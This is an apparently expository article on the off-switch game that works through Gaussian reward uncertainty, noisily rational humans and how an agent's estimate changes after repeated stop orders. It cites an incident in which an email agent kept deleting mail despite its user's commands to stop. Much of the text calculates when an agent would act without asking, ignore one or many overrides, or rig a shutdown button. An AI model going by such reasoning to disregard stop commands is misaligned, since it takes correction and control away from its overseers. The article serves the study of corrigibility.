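# The expected value of not shutting down: Gaussian reward uncertainty and repeated human overrides

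## What decision does the model describe?

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person and has to decide whether to let her stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model to study an old worry in AI safety, that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The paper showed that a machine that is unsure what its user wants can have a reason to leave the switch alone, because her decision to press it is evidence about what she wants. The model can also be used to calculate the machine's estimate of how much it would be worth to her if it carried on after she had said stop.

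In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, but it began clearing out old mail anyway. According to the software developer Simon Willison, she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 in the evening, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she reportedly had to end the program from the computer that hosted it. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her as saying she ran to that computer "like I was defusing a bomb".

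Yue's explanation is that her inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense its record of the conversation, and lost her instruction to wait in the process. Nothing suggests that it weighed her commands and decided against them. The off-switch game concerns a different kind of agent, one that receives the command, understands it and works out what to do about it. This idealised agent always picks the option with the highest expected value, but Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that nothing in the transformer architecture behind current language models obviously corresponds to such a rule.

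### The rules of the game

The model has two players, a human and an agent. The agent is considering an action and moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can shut itself down. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow or stop it.

U is the value of the action to the human, compared with the agent shutting down and doing nothing. Setting the value of shutting down to 0 loses no generality, because only differences in value affect the choice. If U is negative, the human is better off with the agent off.

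| The agent's choice | She would allow it | She would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is the payoff to both players. The agent's goal is the human's welfare, and it has no separate interest in the action or in its own survival. The two players differ in what they know. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) represents this difference as an extra move at the start, in which chance picks U and only the human sees the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she cannot write down her utility function correctly, as is usually the case when people set goals for complex systems, so she cannot simply tell the agent U. They add that even an agent with a perfect copy of her goals could need an off switch, since she might know some fact about the world that it lacks.

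Asking is free in this game. The table has no entry for delay, or for the nuisance of answering.

### What the agent believes

An expected value is an average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Neth illustrates the idea with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, a software assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. The average is 10, so booking is better than doing nothing. Rob could also ask Alice first. If she answers correctly, she approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. The rest of the time nothing happens, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

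For much of their analysis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace Russell's flat range with a Gaussian prior, a normal distribution (bell curve) that describes what the agent believes about U before the human has said anything. The mean μ is the agent's best estimate of U, and the standard deviation σ measures how far off that estimate may be. The agent is about 68% confident that U lies within one σ of μ and about 95% confident that it lies within two. However large μ is, some probability remains below zero, so the agent never completely rules out that its action is harmful.

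The bell curve is convenient because it describes the whole belief with two numbers and makes the averages easy to compute. Wängberg and colleagues object that normally distributed beliefs are often not a natural assumption, and they built a version of the game that accepts any distribution. They make the same objection to the usual model of the human.

### How the human decides

A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Real people slip, and some should not have the switch at all: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. For ordinary lapses they use a *noisily rational* human, who allows the action with probability

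P(allow | U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The vertical bar means "given". The noise level β has the same units as U, and only their ratio matters.

| U | −3β | −2β | −β | 0 | β | 2β | 3β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she allows the action | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

When U equals β, she allows a good action about 73% of the time and wrongly stops it the other 27%. When U is three times β, she is wrong about one time in twenty, and for larger U her error rate falls roughly exponentially. She is perfectly rational if β is zero and chooses at random with even odds if β is infinite.

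This is an optimistic model of human error. The human makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and she almost never approves an action that would cause a large loss. No value of β in the formula describes someone who approves a disastrous action because she has misread the proposal.

The formula is what lets the agent learn from her, by way of Bayes' rule. The rule gives the *posterior*, the belief after the evidence is in:

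P(U | stop) = P(stop | U) × P(U) / P(stop).

The agent multiplies the prior probability of each possible value of U by the probability that she would say stop if that value were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that U can only be +1 (the action is good) or −1 (the action is bad), that β is 1, and that the agent is 80% sure of +1. She says stop 27% of the time when the action is good and 73% of the time when it is bad. The products are 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.215 and 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.146, which add up to 0.361. One command to stop therefore raises the agent's probability that the action is bad from 20% to 0.146 / 0.361, or about 40%, so the agent still considers the action more likely good than bad.

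The agent updates a Gaussian prior the same way. It multiplies the height of the bell curve at each U by 1/(1 + exp(U/β)), the chance of a stop at that U. This shrinks the right side of the curve much more than the left, and the result is no longer exactly Gaussian.

### When uncertainty about the goal matters

For an agent that can only act or shut down, σ is irrelevant. Acting is worth μ on average however uncertain the agent is, so it should act if μ is positive. A similar result holds in any Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. An agent that is unsure which of several reward functions is right behaves exactly as if their average were the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that this is why so much AI research ignores uncertainty about the goal. They add that the result holds only if the agent has no way of learning more about the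 reward.

That condition fails when someone who knows U holds an off switch. In the hotel example, if Rob replaces the range of possible values with its mean, 10, he will calculate that Alice is certain to approve and that asking is worth 10, the same as booking outright. With the full range, asking is worth 18. The difference of 8 comes from the bookings Alice would refuse, which make up 40% of the cases and have an average value of −20 to her. Asking lets Rob book in some cases and hold back in others, and a calculation that uses only the mean leaves out that option.

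The benefit of waiting depends on the answer being hers. Suppose lightning decides instead, with even odds, whether the booking goes ahead. Waiting is then worth half of 10, which is less than booking. More generally, if a random event lets the action through with probability p, waiting for it is worth p × μ. This is between zero and μ, so it is never more than the better of shutting down and acting. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, because lightning is equally likely whatever U is and so doesn't change the agent's belief about U.

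An agent may learn that its user presses the off switch on 40% of occasions without learning that her presses depend on what is good for her. It will then treat her as a hazard in the environment, like lightning, and if μ is positive, it has a reason to disable the switch.

### The earlier attempt to make agents indifferent

Before the off-switch game, the main formal proposal was to make the agent indifferent to whether the button was pressed. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI's obvious response is to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong asked what would change if the AI did not care whether the explosives went off.

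*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent with a shutdown button. The agent pursues an ordinary goal, possibly flawed, until someone presses the button, and then switches to a shutdown goal. It has an incentive to prevent the press if the shutdown goal yields too little utility, and to cause the press if that goal yields too much. The paper therefore adds a correction to the shutdown utility so that the agent's expected utility is the same whether or not the button is pressed. The agent then shuts down when told to, and it will not give up any of its ordinary goal merely to change the odds of a press.

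They also showed how the fix fails. The agent won't give up any expected payoff, however little, to make the machines it builds obey the button too. It can also raise its expected payoff by rigging the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays up only on heads. The correction gives the agent the value of heads even when the button is pressed, so its expected payoff rises from 5 to 10.

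Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about the goal would do any better. They gave the example of an agent built to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work best, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that a press of the switch is evidence about the goal itself and that the agent knows how presses depend on U. A real agent might be wrong about that relationship.

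### Acting, deferring and carrying on

The value of acting at once is μ. The value of deferring is the average, over all possible values of U, of U times the probability that the human allows the action, since actions she stops count as zero. The agent's incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative, acting at once or shutting down. The values of acting and deferring are both expectations before the human responds.

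The value of continuing after an override is calculated later, once the human has said "stop". It is the average value of U given that she said so. We write m(n) for this average after n overrides, so m(0) = μ. It can be positive even for an agent that was right to defer. Deferring commits the agent to doing what she says, which Neth stresses is different from collecting information and then deciding for oneself. An agent that gets her answer but keeps the final decision can also hear "stop" and go ahead.

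The original game does not include that option. When the human presses the switch, the agent turns off, the payoff is zero and the game ends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as a one-shot decision problem and leave play over several rounds to future work. A second override makes sense only if the agent could disregard the first, so the overrides have to be messages the agent can ignore, like the ones Yue typed into her phone. Her action at the computer was closer to the game's off switch.

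As a running example, suppose the agent is an assistant that proposes to tidy its user's inbox. Let U be the hours of her time this would save, and set μ = σ = β = 1. The assistant expects the tidying to save her an hour. It is about 68% sure that the saving would be between zero and two hours, and it sees a 16% chance that tidying would leave her worse off. If the tidying really would save an hour, she allows it 73% of the time. Averaging over its uncertainty about U, the assistant expects her to say stop about 30% of the time. That is nearly twice the chance that the tidying is harmful, and most of the stops would be mistakes. Measuring U in minutes would change all three parameters to 60 and multiply every value by 60, which would not affect any decision.

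## What is it worth to let the human decide?

Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and E for an average over the agent's belief. The incentive to defer, which is the value of deferring minus that of the better alternative, is then

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(μ, 0).

For the inbox assistant, acting at once is worth 1 hour of its user's time and deferring is worth 0.875 hours. Δ is therefore −0.125, so asking would leave her about seven and a half minutes worse off on average. The assistant prefers to tidy the inbox without asking, even though its only goal is her benefit and it knows it may be wrong.

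This is because she would block more good than harm. When tidying helps, it saves her 77 minutes on average, and she wrongly stops it about a quarter of the time. It hurts in only 16% of cases, where it wastes about half an hour of her time on average. Averaged over everything the assistant thinks possible, her mistaken stops lose 0.184 hours (about 11 minutes) and her correct ones save 0.058 hours (about 3.5 minutes).

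### Splitting the incentive in two

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a formula for Δ, their Theorem 2, that separates what the agent gains from her judgement from what it loses by handing over the decision. The derivation starts from a fact about averages. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

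E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + Cov(U, π(U)).

The covariance is positive if she tends to allow better actions more often. What remains is to subtract max(μ, 0):

- If μ is positive, Δ = Cov(U, π(U)) − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), and 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she stops the action.
- If μ is negative, Δ = Cov(U, π(U)) − |μ|E[π(U)], and E[π(U)] is the probability that she allows it.

Either way, the probability multiplying |μ| is the chance that she reverses the agent's best guess. If C (for correction) is the event that she does, then Δ = Cov(U, π(U)) − |μ|Pr(C), whatever the shape of the agent's belief.

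The Gaussian assumption comes in with Stein's identity, a result in probability theory named after the statistician Charles Stein. If U is Gaussian and f is a smooth function whose slope f′ has a finite average, then

E[(U − μ)f(U)] = σ²E[f′(U)].

The left side is the covariance of U and f(U). Ross (2011), in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, proves the identity by what is essentially integration by parts. The height g(u) of the bell curve has the slope g′(u) = −(u − μ)g(u)/σ², so (u − μ)g(u) can be replaced by −σ²g′(u):

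∫(u − μ)f(u)g(u)du = −σ²∫f(u)g′(u)du = σ²∫f′(u)g(u)du.

The last step moves the derivative from g to f. It leaves nothing over at the ends, because g falls to zero so quickly. Setting f = π gives Theorem 2:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

The cases for positive and negative μ are swapped in the original paper's printed proof. Equation 4, which covers an agent that knows U exactly, has the same error. As printed, it makes Δ non-negative for every kind of human, which contradicts the corollary it is meant to prove. The theorem is correct despite these errors.

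The term |μ|Pr(C) is the loss the agent would expect from deferring if the human's decisions were unrelated to U, as with the lightning in the hotel example. The term σ²E[π′(U)] is the expected gain from her decisions depending on U. The slope π′(U) measures how much more likely she is to allow the action when it is slightly better. For a noisily rational human, it equals π(U)(1 − π(U))/β, which peaks at 1/(4β) when U is zero and falls as U moves away from zero in either direction. The agent therefore gains little from asking someone who gives nearly the same answer every time, or someone whose β is large. If the average slope is negative, so that on average she is more likely to stop better actions, deferring is never the best choice.

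### Numbers for the running example

The average of a logistic curve over a Gaussian has no general closed form, but *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution* (Pirjol, 2026) gives exact values at evenly spaced means. With β = 1, the probability of an override at mean μ + σ² equals exp(−μ − σ²/2) times the probability that the human allows the action at mean μ. At mean zero, she allows it half the time. The assistant's case has mean 1 and σ² = 1, so Pr(override) = ½e^(−1/2), or about 0.303.

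*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes a shortcut for other values, which is to divide μ by √(1 + 0.39σ²) and calculate her response at that single value of U. For the assistant, the result is 0.300.

The table holds μ and β at 1 and varies the assistant's uncertainty. Numerical integration supplies the values that have no exact form.

| σ | Gain from her judgement, σ²E[π′(U)] | Loss from handing over, μPr(override) | Δ |
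|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.279 | −0.231 |
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.303 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.352 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.991 | 0.387 | 0.604 |

At σ = 2 the assistant defers, because σ² is four times as large as at σ = 1, which outweighs the fall in the average slope from 0.178 to 0.140. The slope is lower because more of the belief lies far from zero.

The plots by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the same pattern over a wider range. For a perfectly rational human, Δ is never negative, and it grows with σ and shrinks as μ moves away from zero. For a noisily rational human, they plotted Δ against σ and β for several values of μ. Δ is highest where the agent is uncertain and the human reliable, and lowest where the agent is nearly certain and the human very noisy. The driverless car with the toddler is an example of the second case. Where Δ is negative, the agent acts at once if μ is positive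 and shuts itself down if μ is negative. When μ is exactly zero, there is no boundary at Δ = 0, because the agent has no best guess for the human to overturn. Raising σ artificially would also make an agent more inclined to defer, but less useful.

For σ = β = 1, Pirjol's exact values of Δ are zero at μ = 0.5, −0.184 at 1.5, −0.178 at 2.5 and −0.116 at 3.5. The expected loss from asking is largest when the action is moderately valuable, and it shrinks as μ rises further because a noisily rational human seldom stops a very good action.

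An agent with no uncertainty (σ = 0) gains nothing by letting the human decide. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tested this with agents that had to learn a person's tastes. In each of 1,000 simulations, the agent saw 30 noisy choices by the person and then decided whether to act, defer or do nothing. An agent that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Three agents that kept some measure of their uncertainty did defer, and the choice of approximation made little difference.

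### The estimate after an override

Asking changes the outcome only if the human disagrees with the agent. If μ is positive and she allows the action, the agent does what it would have done anyway. If she stops it, the agent gets zero instead of the action's value. The whole effect of asking therefore comes from the cases in which she says stop:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − E[U] = −E[(1 − π(U))U].

By Bayes' rule, the last average is the probability of an override times m(1), the agent's estimate of U after one override. So for positive μ,

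Δ = −Pr(override) × m(1).

Whether or not its belief is Gaussian, the agent defers exactly when a single override would turn its estimate negative. In the running example, one "stop" lowers the assistant's estimate from 1 hour to 0.413. Multiplying 0.413 by the probability of an override, 0.303, gives the loss of 0.125 from deferring. The assistant expects that it would still think tidying worthwhile after an order to stop, so it doesn't defer. With σ = 2, an override would lower the estimate to −0.60, so it does defer. If the human is noisily rational, the agent switches to deferring when σ² exceeds 2βμ, which here means σ above about 1.41.

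If μ is negative, the agent would shut down if it had to decide alone, so asking her matters only if she says yes. It therefore defers exactly when her approval would turn its estimate positive. The logistic curve treats gains and losses symmetrically, so an assistant with μ = −1 and σ = β = 1 also has a Δ of −0.125. It would shut itself down without asking, because she might approve by mistake.

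This limits how much safety the off-switch game can guarantee. The agent lets her use the switch when it expects to agree with her decision, and bypasses her when it expects to think she is mistaken. An agent that defers because Δ is positive also never prefers to continue after the first override. Its estimate could stay positive after an override only if it had deferred for a reason outside the calculation, such as a rule imposed by its designers.

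### When asking has a price or the human knows less

If asking carries a penalty, the agent should ask only if Δ exceeds it. With σ = 2, asking is worth 0.21 hours, or about twelve and a half minutes, to the inbox user, so the assistant should ask only if reading and answering the request would take her less time than that. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an agent that is certain of U will bypass even a perfectly rational human if there is any penalty for asking. They conclude that a person who values the off switch should not penalise the agent for communicating.

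The formula for Δ assumes that the human knows U. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which she lacks a crucial fact. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the floor operator cannot see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. A safe grab is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so the expected value is 49 and she would let the robot proceed.

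Tong's robot can only proceed or ask, and asking lowers utility by 100. It predicts that she would say yes, so it makes the dangerous grab without asking. If the two had agreed beforehand that a request means danger, she would have stopped it. That arrangement would be worth 96 more on average than always proceeding, even though the robot is unsure how she values the possible outcomes. Making her more rational would not help, because saying yes is already the rational answer given what she knows.

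### Five numbers instead of two curves

Wängberg and colleagues, whose version of the game drops both curves, summarise the situation in five numbers:

- p, the probability that U is zero or more;
- G, the average gain when it is;
- L, the average size of the loss when U is negative (they use the negative average itself);
- r₊, the probability that the human decides correctly when U is zero or more;
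- r₋, the probability that she decides correctly when U is negative.

Acting at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L. If the agent defers, it collects the gain only when she correctly allows a good action, and suffers the loss only when she wrongly allows a bad one. Deferring is therefore worth p·r₊·G − (1 − p)(1 − r₋)L. Subtracting, acting beats deferring when

p(1 − r₊)G > (1 − p)r₋L.

The left side is the good she would block, and the right side is the harm she would prevent. Acting is the best choice overall only if it also beats shutting down, which requires pG > (1 − p)L.

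In the hotel example, p is 0.6, G is 30 and L is 20. Suppose Alice has the same probability r of deciding correctly for good and bad bookings. Rob should then book without asking if 18(1 − r) > 8r, or r < 18/26. So he should ask her if she is right more than about 69% of the time.

The paper's statements of these results contain slips. Its Theorem 9 has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋. Under its Corollary 10, the agent should act when the sum of two terms is positive, but neither term can be positive, so read literally, the corollary implies that acting is never better than deferring.

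Multiplying r₊ by G assumes that the human is as likely to stop a very good action as a barely good one, and the product for losses makes the same assumption about bad actions. The five numbers are therefore not always sufficient, although Wängberg and colleagues present them as sufficient for any belief and any pattern of human error. A noisily rational human makes mostly small mistakes, so the formula overstates the damage. For the inbox assistant, r₊ is 0.757 and r₋ is 0.621, and the formula gives deferring a value of 0.788 hours when the true figure is 0.875. With σ = 1.5, the formula favours acting when the assistant should defer. Averaging U over the cases she allows corrects the error, but takes more than five numbers.

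Benavoli and colleagues also object to how Wängberg and colleagues model human error, which is as a person who sometimes maximises her true utility and sometimes minimises it. This is mathematically harmless with only two options, because the wrong choice is then the worse one, but Benavoli and colleagues call it counterintuitive. They prefer to model a person who compares two noisy impressions, one of the action and one of the alternative.

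### What the bell curve leaves out

The Gaussian assumption is what lets Stein's identity turn a covariance into a variance times an average slope. If the human's noise is Gaussian too, even the remaining averages have closed forms, which Benavoli and colleagues work out. Suppose the alternative is worth exactly zero, and let s² be σ² plus the variance of the noise in her comparison. Deferring is then worth

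μΦ(μ/s) + (σ²/s)φ(μ/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With the noise set so that her responses near zero match those of a noisily rational human with β = 1, the assistant's Δ is −0.114 instead of −0.125. At σ = 2 it is 0.230 instead of 0.210. The choice between these two models of human error matters little here.

The shape of the agent's belief can matter more. According to *Stein-type covariance identities* (Ernst, Reinert and Swan, 2018), the Gaussian is the only distribution for which the multiplier in Stein's identity is constant. For other distributions, a function of U called the Stein kernel replaces σ² and has to stay inside the average. For Rob's flat range from −40 to 60, the kernel is (60 − U)(U + 40)/2. A perfectly rational Alice switches from stopping to allowing at U = 0, so only the kernel's value there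 counts. It is 1,200, compared with a variance of 833. Multiplying it by the probability density of 0.01 gives a gain of 12, and subtracting the loss of 10 × 0.4 leaves a Δ of 8, as before. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation gives 7.2, which is fairly close.

A Gaussian has thin tails, meaning it assigns almost no probability to values many standard deviations from the mean, so it can understate the value of asking when an action carries a small risk of disaster. Suppose tidying the inbox might destroy records that would take 50 hours to replace. The assistant's Gaussian belief, with μ = σ = 1, puts the probability of such a loss below one in 10^500. Yet if the real chance were just over one in 400, asking would be worthwhile, because the user would almost certainly stop an action that bad. The assistant's best estimate of the value of tidying would still be positive, at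 about 0.87 hours.

Fitting a wider Gaussian does not solve the problem, because the agent then overestimates what it would gain by asking. At the break-even point the true Δ is zero, but a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation gives a Δ of about half an hour. This happens because the wider curve spreads the risk over many moderate losses.

In practice, how thin the tails are depends on where the estimate of U comes from. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reward models, which learn from human judgements to score the output of language models. They call an error heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. If a reward model's overestimates are heavy-tailed, an action's true value may be far below the agent's estimate. In their tests of two open reward models, the scores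 were mostly roughly normally distributed, though one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. This is only indirect evidence about the errors, since the tests measured scores. Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward models may still have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common in real-world data.

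## What is continuing worth after one override, and after many?

The inbox assistant doesn't ask before it tidies, because Δ is negative. Suppose its user notices before it has moved anything and tells it to stop. The assistant can ignore the message, so it now has to decide whether to shut down or continue. Shutting down is still worth 0, while continuing is now worth m(1), the average of U over everything the assistant still thinks possible.

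Applying Bayes' rule at whole hours is enough to calculate that average (the heights are relative to the peak at one hour):

| U (hours) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the prior | 0.0003 | 0.011 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.011 |
| Chance of an override | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| Product | 0.0003 | 0.0098 | 0.0989 | 0.3033 | 0.2689 | 0.0723 | 0.0064 | 0.0002 |

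The products add up to 0.760. Multiplying each product by its U and adding the results gives 0.314. The estimate is therefore 0.314 / 0.760 = 0.413 hours, or about 25 minutes, and a finer grid gives the same three digits. The estimate is still positive, so the assistant continues.

If she says stop again, the assistant multiplies the bottom row by the chances of an override a second time. After n overrides, the height of the posterior at U is proportional to

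exp(−(U − μ)²/2σ²) × (1/(1 + exp(U/β)))ⁿ,

and m(n) is the mean of that curve.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only one command, but their model extends to many if U stays the same throughout and if each command is a new noisy judgement of U, independent of the others given U. The second assumption is strong, since three messages typed within two minutes, like Yue's, are hardly three separate judgements. The agents that Benavoli and colleagues describe also update on a set of noisy choices before comparing payoffs, though their prior covers a person's entire utility function rather than a single number.

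The estimate m(n) also omits the burden on the human of overriding repeatedly. Tong includes this burden in a version of the oversight game with many rounds, where a shutdown lasts only until the next round. In that version, it is the human who learns, from the results of the actions she allows. Even once she is certain that a type of action is harmful, she has to reject each new request, and the burdens of asking and overriding recur every round.

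### When the estimate turns negative

The posterior has no simple formula for its mean, but the sign of the mean follows from a short piece of algebra. The chance of one override can be split into two factors:

1/(1 + exp(U/β)) = exp(−U/2β) / (2cosh(U/2β)).

Here cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, cosh(x) = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, which has the same value at x and −x. The second factor is therefore the same for a gain and a loss of equal size. It makes values of U near zero more probable and extreme values less probable. All the evidence about whether the action is good or bad comes from exp(−U/2β).

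Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential slides the curve along without changing its width. After n overrides, the factors exp(−U/2β) have moved the centre of the prior from μ to

μ − nσ²/(2β).

The remaining factor, 1/coshⁿ(U/2β), is symmetric about zero. If the shifted curve has its centre above zero, it is higher at every positive value than at the matching negative value, and multiplying by a symmetric factor cannot change that. The mean is then positive. By the same reasoning, it is negative if the centre is below zero, and exactly zero if the centre is at zero. So m(n) has the same sign as μ − nσ²/(2β), and continuing looks bad once

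n > 2βμ/σ².

The inbox assistant's threshold is 2. After two overrides its estimate is exactly zero and it has no preference between tidying and stopping, but after a third it stops.

Comparing the odds of opposite values shows where the threshold comes from. The assistant initially considers a saving of one hour about 7.4 times as likely as a loss of one hour. Each override divides those odds by e, or about 2.7, so they fall to 2.7 after one override, 1 after two and 0.37 after three. For a saving or loss of two hours, the odds start at about 55 to 1 and each override divides them by e², or about 7.4, so they also reach even after two overrides. With a Gaussian prior, larger stakes raise the starting odds and the divisor to the same power, so every pair of opposite values reaches even odds after two overrides.

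Few other priors have this property. If Rob thinks that the hotel booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60, each gain up to 40 is initially as likely as a loss of the same size, and one override makes the loss more likely. The values from 40 to 60 have no matching losses. Whether one override makes the booking look bad then depends on how much weight those values still carry, and no formula as simple as 2βμ/σ² gives the answer.

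The case n = 1 also determines when the agent defers, which is exactly when a single answer against its best guess would change the sign of its estimate. For positive μ, this requires σ² > 2βμ. For negative μ, the answer against its best guess is a message to go on, which raises the mean by the same σ²/(2β), so the condition in both cases is σ² > 2β|μ|. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a condition for deferring that contains two averages over the agent's belief. With a Gaussian belief and a noisily rational human, it reduces to this inequality. The boundary they plotted between deferring and not deferring is therefore the parabola β = σ²/(2|μ|).

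Pirjol derives the same boundary by studying the integral, without mentioning agents. In the game's terms, one of his exact results is that the average of the product of U and the chance of an override is zero when μ = σ²/(2β).

### Four overrides in a row

In the running example the estimate develops as follows.

| Overrides so far, n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(n), in hours | 1 | 0.413 | 0 | −0.302 | −0.533 |
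| Predicted chance that the next command is another override | 0.303 | 0.413 | 0.5 | 0.566 | 0.617 |
| Chance, before any command, of at least this many in a row | 1 | 0.303 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.035 |

The appearance of 0.413 in two rows is an accident of setting all three parameters to 1.

Multiplying the predicted chances together gives the bottom row. At the start, the assistant assigns a 6% chance to its user's first three commands all being to stop, so the run of commands that changes its decision is unusual but not very surprising.

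The threshold rises quickly as the agent becomes more confident. With σ = 0.1, the assistant is about 95% sure that tidying would save between 48 and 72 minutes, and 2βμ/σ² is 200. It would keep tidying through 199 consecutive orders to stop, even though it would beforehand have put the probability of just ten such orders in a row at about two in a million. A person would conclude long before the 199th order that something was wrong with her assumptions, but this agent can revise only its estimate of U.

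### Why each override counts for less

The first override lowers the assistant's estimate by 0.587 hours, the second by 0.413, the third by 0.302 and the fourth by 0.231. An exact identity explains why each drop is smaller than the last.

Let s(U) = 1 − π(U) be the chance of an override. The chance of n overrides in a row, for a given U, is sⁿ, and its slope is −(n/β)πsⁿ. Stein's identity, applied to sⁿ, gives

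E[(U − μ)sⁿ] = −(nσ²/β)E[πsⁿ].

Dividing both sides by E[sⁿ] turns averages over the prior into averages over the posterior. The left side becomes m(n) − μ. On the right, the average of π over the posterior is the probability, as the agent sees it after n overrides, that the next command will be to go on. Calling that probability q(n),

m(n) = μ − (nσ²/β) × q(n).

For example, after three overrides, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.434 to the next command being to continue, and 1 − 3 × 0.434 = −0.302.

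Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026), in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*, use the same tools to speed up the fitting of statistical models. They combine Stein's identity with a formula that links the probability of one run of identical answers to the probability of the next longer run. In one example, they predict low birth weight.

The factor nσ²/β grows in proportion to the number of overrides. It is how far the estimate would have fallen if the agent were still certain that her next command would be to go on. But each override makes the agent expect that command less, so q(n) shrinks as n grows. The agent learns little from a command it already expected. In the running example, q falls from 0.587 after one override to 0.5, 0.434 and 0.383 after the next three.

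The third override divides the odds of a one-hour saving against a one-hour loss by e, just as the first did, but it lowers the estimate only about half as much. This is because the plausible values of U by then lie closer to zero or below it, where her chance of saying stop varies less with U.

### After hundreds of overrides

The estimated value of continuing falls to −1.3 hours after 10 overrides, −3.2 after 100 and −5.2 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in overrides lowers it by only about 1.9 hours. If every override had as much effect as the first, the estimate would be near −58 after 100.

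The reason lies in what a long run of identical orders can rule out. When U is well below zero, the chance that she would say go on is close to exp(U/β). The chance of getting n overrides and no permission at all is then about

exp(−n × exp(U/β)).

This is close to 1 if U is far below −β ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm, and close to 0 if U is far above it. So n overrides act as a soft ceiling on U at about −β ln n. With β = 1, the ceiling is at −4.6 hours after 100 overrides and −6.9 hours after 1,000. The agent's prior gives such low values little probability, so the posterior settles somewhat above the ceiling.

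The identity makes this more precise. Writing F for the total fall, μ − m(n), and replacing q(n) by exp(m(n)/β) gives F ≈ (nσ²/β) × exp((μ − F)/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging,

F ≈ β ln n + μ − β ln(βF/σ²).

As n grows, the first term outgrows the others, so the estimate eventually falls by an amount of order β ln n. For 1,000 overrides, the approximation gives an estimate of −5.1 hours. The last term also grows, but very slowly, so a tenfold increase in n still lowers the estimate by only 1.9 hours, rather than the full β ln 10, or 2.3 hours.

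A noisily rational human would stop a five-hour loss more than 99% of the time and a fifty-hour loss every time. The agent can learn from her orders that the action is bad, but after a while they give it almost no information about how bad. It has to estimate that from its prior, and a Gaussian prior gives almost no weight to values far below the ceiling.

If the assistant adds the one-in-400 chance of a 50-hour loss to its usual bell curve, each override lowers its estimate by more than the last. The estimate goes from 0.87 hours to 0, −0.98, −2.2 and −3.8 over the first four overrides. Her orders are weak evidence against a modest saving, but the assistant would expect them if tidying were disastrous, so four of them raise the probability of disaster from one in 400 to about one in 15. The shrinking steps under the Gaussian alone are therefore partly due to its thin tails.

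### When she sometimes says go on

Real users change their minds. A message to go on has the probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/β)) = exp(U/2β) / (2cosh(U/2β)),

which has the same symmetric factor as an override and the opposite exponential. After n overrides and k permissions, the centre of the shifted bell curve is at μ − (n − k)σ²/(2β). Only the surplus of overrides over permissions matters for the sign. The inbox assistant has no preference after two overrides, or after three and a permission, or after twelve and ten permissions, and the order in which they arrive is irrelevant.

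The size of the estimate depends on the total number of answers. One override and one permission lower the assistant's estimate from 1 hour to 0.704. Two of each lower it to 0.533, and ten of each to about 0.17. She divides her answers evenly when U is near zero, so a long, evenly split record is good evidence that tidying would make little difference to her.

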